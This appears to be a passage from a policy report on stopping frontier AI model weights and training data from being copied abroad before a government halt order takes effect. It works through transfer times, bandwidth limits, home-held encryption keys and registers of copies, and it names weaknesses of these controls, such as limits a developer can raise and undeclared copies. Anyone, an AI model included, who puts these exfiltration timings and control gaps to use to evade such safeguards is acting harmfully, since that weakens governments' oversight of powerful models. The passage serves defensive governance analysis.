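### How much could leave before an order takes effect

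The next table shows how much data can cross a border before an order stops the copy. The fast and slow columns use the speeds from the earlier schedules, 10 GB/s and 1.25 GB/s. The last column is for outgoing traffic limited to 1 Gb/s.

| Delay before the order takes effect | Fast link | Slow link | 1 Gb/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36 TB | 4.5 TB | 0.45 TB |
| 4 hours 21 minutes (June ultimatum to letter) | 157 TB | 20 TB | 2 TB |
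| 1 day | 864 TB | 108 TB | 11 TB |
| 3 days | 2.6 PB | 324 TB | 32 TB |
| 1 week | 6 PB | 756 TB | 76 TB |

Even if officials learn of a copy the moment it begins and act as fast as they did in June, the weights of a finished model will already have left the country at either link speed. The fast link will also have moved all the data for a run in progress, a 150 TB checkpoint and 150 TB of tokens. The slow link will have moved about a third of those 300 TB after a day. Developers have good reason to send the newest checkpoint last, so that third would be training data, and the order could still stop the checkpoint from leaving the country.

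Officials have the most time to stop transfers of large datasets. After one day, the fast link has carried only 17% of the 5 PB multimodal dataset and the slow link 2%. A dataset transfer may thus be a warning that a checkpoint will follow. An order served at that stage should cover all the project's files by name, including the weights, because a developer told only to stop sending the dataset could still lawfully send the smaller, more valuable files.

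### Do files move too fast for any order?

One school of thought concludes from figures like these that governments have to act before a developer has any reason to move. The argument has three premises:

1. The files that matter can cross a border in minutes or hours.
2. Officials need about a day to issue an order, and may need much longer to notice that they should.
3. An order cannot undo a copy that has already arrived.

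If all three are true, a rule can stop the files from being moved abroad only if it is in force before a crisis begins.

The claim that files cross in hours is right for weights at nearly every measured speed, and for checkpoints when a fast link already exists. It is wrong for large video collections and for a company that would first have to lease a link. The June timeline supports the claim about how fast officials act. Officials could decide faster by preparing a letter in advance, but that wouldn't help them notice a copy sooner. They may sometimes get earlier signs, though, such as the weeks of preparation before the flight to Malaysia.

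The third premise is the weakest, because an order binds the company wherever its files are. Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos for customers everywhere, and the same rule would have applied to any copy running in a foreign data centre. A government can order a company with staff, money and customers at home to shut down or delete a copy abroad, and the company has strong reasons to obey. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties.

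The premise is true when the copy ends up with someone the government can't punish, whether a foreign buyer, a thief, or a developer prepared to leave the country for good. It is also true of published weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Even an obedient company may be unable to prove that it deleted every copy, which is the difficulty Barnett raises.

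The argument therefore supports advance rules mainly for preventing the loss of weights to people the government cannot reach, because a late order still has a large effect on a company that will stay and obey it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) are more pessimistic. They argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls, whenever it imposes them, and would do better to regulate AI at home. Their argument concerns the technology as a whole, which other countries can develop for themselves. A government may still be able to delay the departure of one particular model, and a delay may be all that a halt order needs to achieve.

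### Are chips and power the real constraint?

The opposite view is that copying time hardly matters:

1. The files are useless without chips, electricity and skilled staff.
2. Those take months or years to assemble, while the files take hours or days to send.
3. Whoever controls the chips can therefore stop a relocated project, whenever its files arrived.

Running a finished model takes only a tiny fraction of the chips that training does, so the argument that chips are needed is strong while a training run is in progress but weak once the weights are finished.

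Even for training, a developer may have already finished the months of preparation. The largest developers rent or own data centres in several countries, and the company behind the Malaysian flights had used its data centre there the year before. When a suitable cluster is ready, copying is the main delay, and it may take only hours.

A different government often controls the chips, as in the Malaysian case. A halt order from Washington or Beijing has no direct force over a Malaysian operator, unless the operator depends on that government for something else, such as its next shipment of chips. Also, if no suitable cluster exists today, copied weights will still work when someone builds one, although they will compare less well with newer models.

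The two arguments differ mostly over whether a cluster large enough to continue the run already exists abroad, in the hands of someone the order doesn't bind. Officials can look this up. If such a cluster exists, hours matter and the first argument is right about training too. If not, a week's delay in the order matters little, because officials can still act against the purchase of chips. For a project in mid-training, officials would therefore learn more by asking where the developer has chips abroad than how fast its links are. For a finished model, neither answer helps much, and the weights must already be under control.

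### Limits on outgoing traffic

Some of that control may already be law in the United States, but outsiders can't tell. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the administration had not published the framework that followed its June executive order on AI, and that it was unclear even which models it covered. The measures below are therefore ones that companies have tried or experts have proposed.

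Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights. The idea is to turn the size of the files into a defence. A limit that ordinary work never reaches can still make a copy take so long that someone notices. The limit needed for a given delay follows from the basic rule:

limit = size of the files ÷ time wanted

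| Load | Copying time at 1 Gb/s | Limit that makes the copy last three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 TB | 3 hours 20 minutes | 46 Mb/s |
| 15 TB | 33 hours | 460 Mb/s |
| 150 TB | 14 days | 4.6 Gb/s |
| 5 PB | 15 months | 154 Gb/s |

With a limit of 1 Gb/s, officials as fast as those of June 2026 could have stopped the copying of a 15 TB checkpoint a few hours before it finished, but they would have been too late to stop the copying of the 1.5 TB of weights. For the weights to take three days to copy, the limit would have to be 46 Mb/s, which is slower than many home connections.

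RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting bandwidth this way. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both could be right, depending on what passes through the limited connection. At 50 tokens a second per user, 46 Mb/s is enough bare text for about 29,000 people at once, so the limit might suit a group of servers that produces only text. It would be far too low for a site that generates video. A company could set a separate limit for each group of servers that holds a copy of the weights, but twenty groups at 46 Mb/s can together send almost 1 Gb/s, so someone has to watch the total as well.

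Legitimate copies would be slower but still possible. A developer that wanted to place 1.5 TB of weights in ten foreign regions, one after another at 1 Gb/s, would need 33 hours, a small part of the time a product launch takes. Moving a video collection would require an exemption, and the regulator would learn of the move in advance from the request.

The main weakness of a network limit is that the company can raise it. Anthropic designed its controls to stop thieves, and they work because Anthropic sets them. If the government is worried about the developer itself, someone else has to set the limit or at least receive an alert when it changes. A cloud provider or carrier could do this for a customer that leases its network. RAND's SL4 includes limits built into hardware, which are harder to change quietly than a software setting. A network limit also doesn't stop people from carrying data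 out on drives, so it has to be combined with physical controls. RAND's higher levels include bans on unauthorized devices, routine inspections and records of everyone who enters. Nor can a network limit protect ideas, which can be sent almost instantly over even a slow connection. Thiergart points out that some of the most valuable secrets of AI companies are a few lines of code.

### Keys held at home

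A developer could also encrypt every copy that goes abroad and keep the keys in its home country. Officials could then focus on the people and machines that release keys instead of on terabytes of traffic, and a halt order would forbid further key releases.

This suits backups and stored datasets. It is harder for a model in use because chips must work with decrypted weights, so a foreign data centre that serves customers needs the key or the decrypted weights on its own machines. RAND's experts agreed that the best answer is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip and can prove to a distant key server which program it is running. The server could release the key only to an approved program. If it stopped responding altogether, the foreign machines might keep running the model until their next restart, but they could not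 load it again afterwards. In mid-2024, RAND judged the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

As with traffic limits, the protection depends on who holds the key. Anthropic requires two people to authorize access to its weights, which protects the company against one dishonest employee. To guard against the company itself, a government would need a share of the control, for instance through a two-part key split between the developer and an agency. Companies would have reason to object, since the agency could then shut down their foreign business simply by not using its part. The key would also have to be generated in a device from which neither side could extract it, to rule out a hidden duplicate.

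### Limits on where copies are stored

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems as early as SL2, because most other controls depend on it. Logging who reads the weights on the main storage system achieves little if a second copy is on a researcher's laptop.

A government could build on this by requiring a register that lists each copy's location, its precision, and whether it includes the optimizer state. The register would show whether a copy is already abroad, which affects the estimates most. It would also let the government set different rules for different files. A complete ban on keeping weights abroad would cut off customers who need the model to run in their own region, but those customers have no use for the training checkpoint. Allowing 4-bit weights in listed foreign data centres while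 keeping checkpoints at home would reduce the developer's sales only slightly, though it would prevent foreign backups and training abroad.

A register is only as reliable as the inspections behind it, and an undeclared copy leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice. Inspectors can check the copies that a company declares and compare the register with the total traffic recorded by the carrier or cloud provider. They can ask the company to explain any difference, such as 2 TB of declared transfers abroad in a month when its provider billed it for 20 TB. This check would take weeks, too slow to stop a copy in progress, but it would give companies a reason to keep the register accurate before an emergency, when officials would have only hours to use it.
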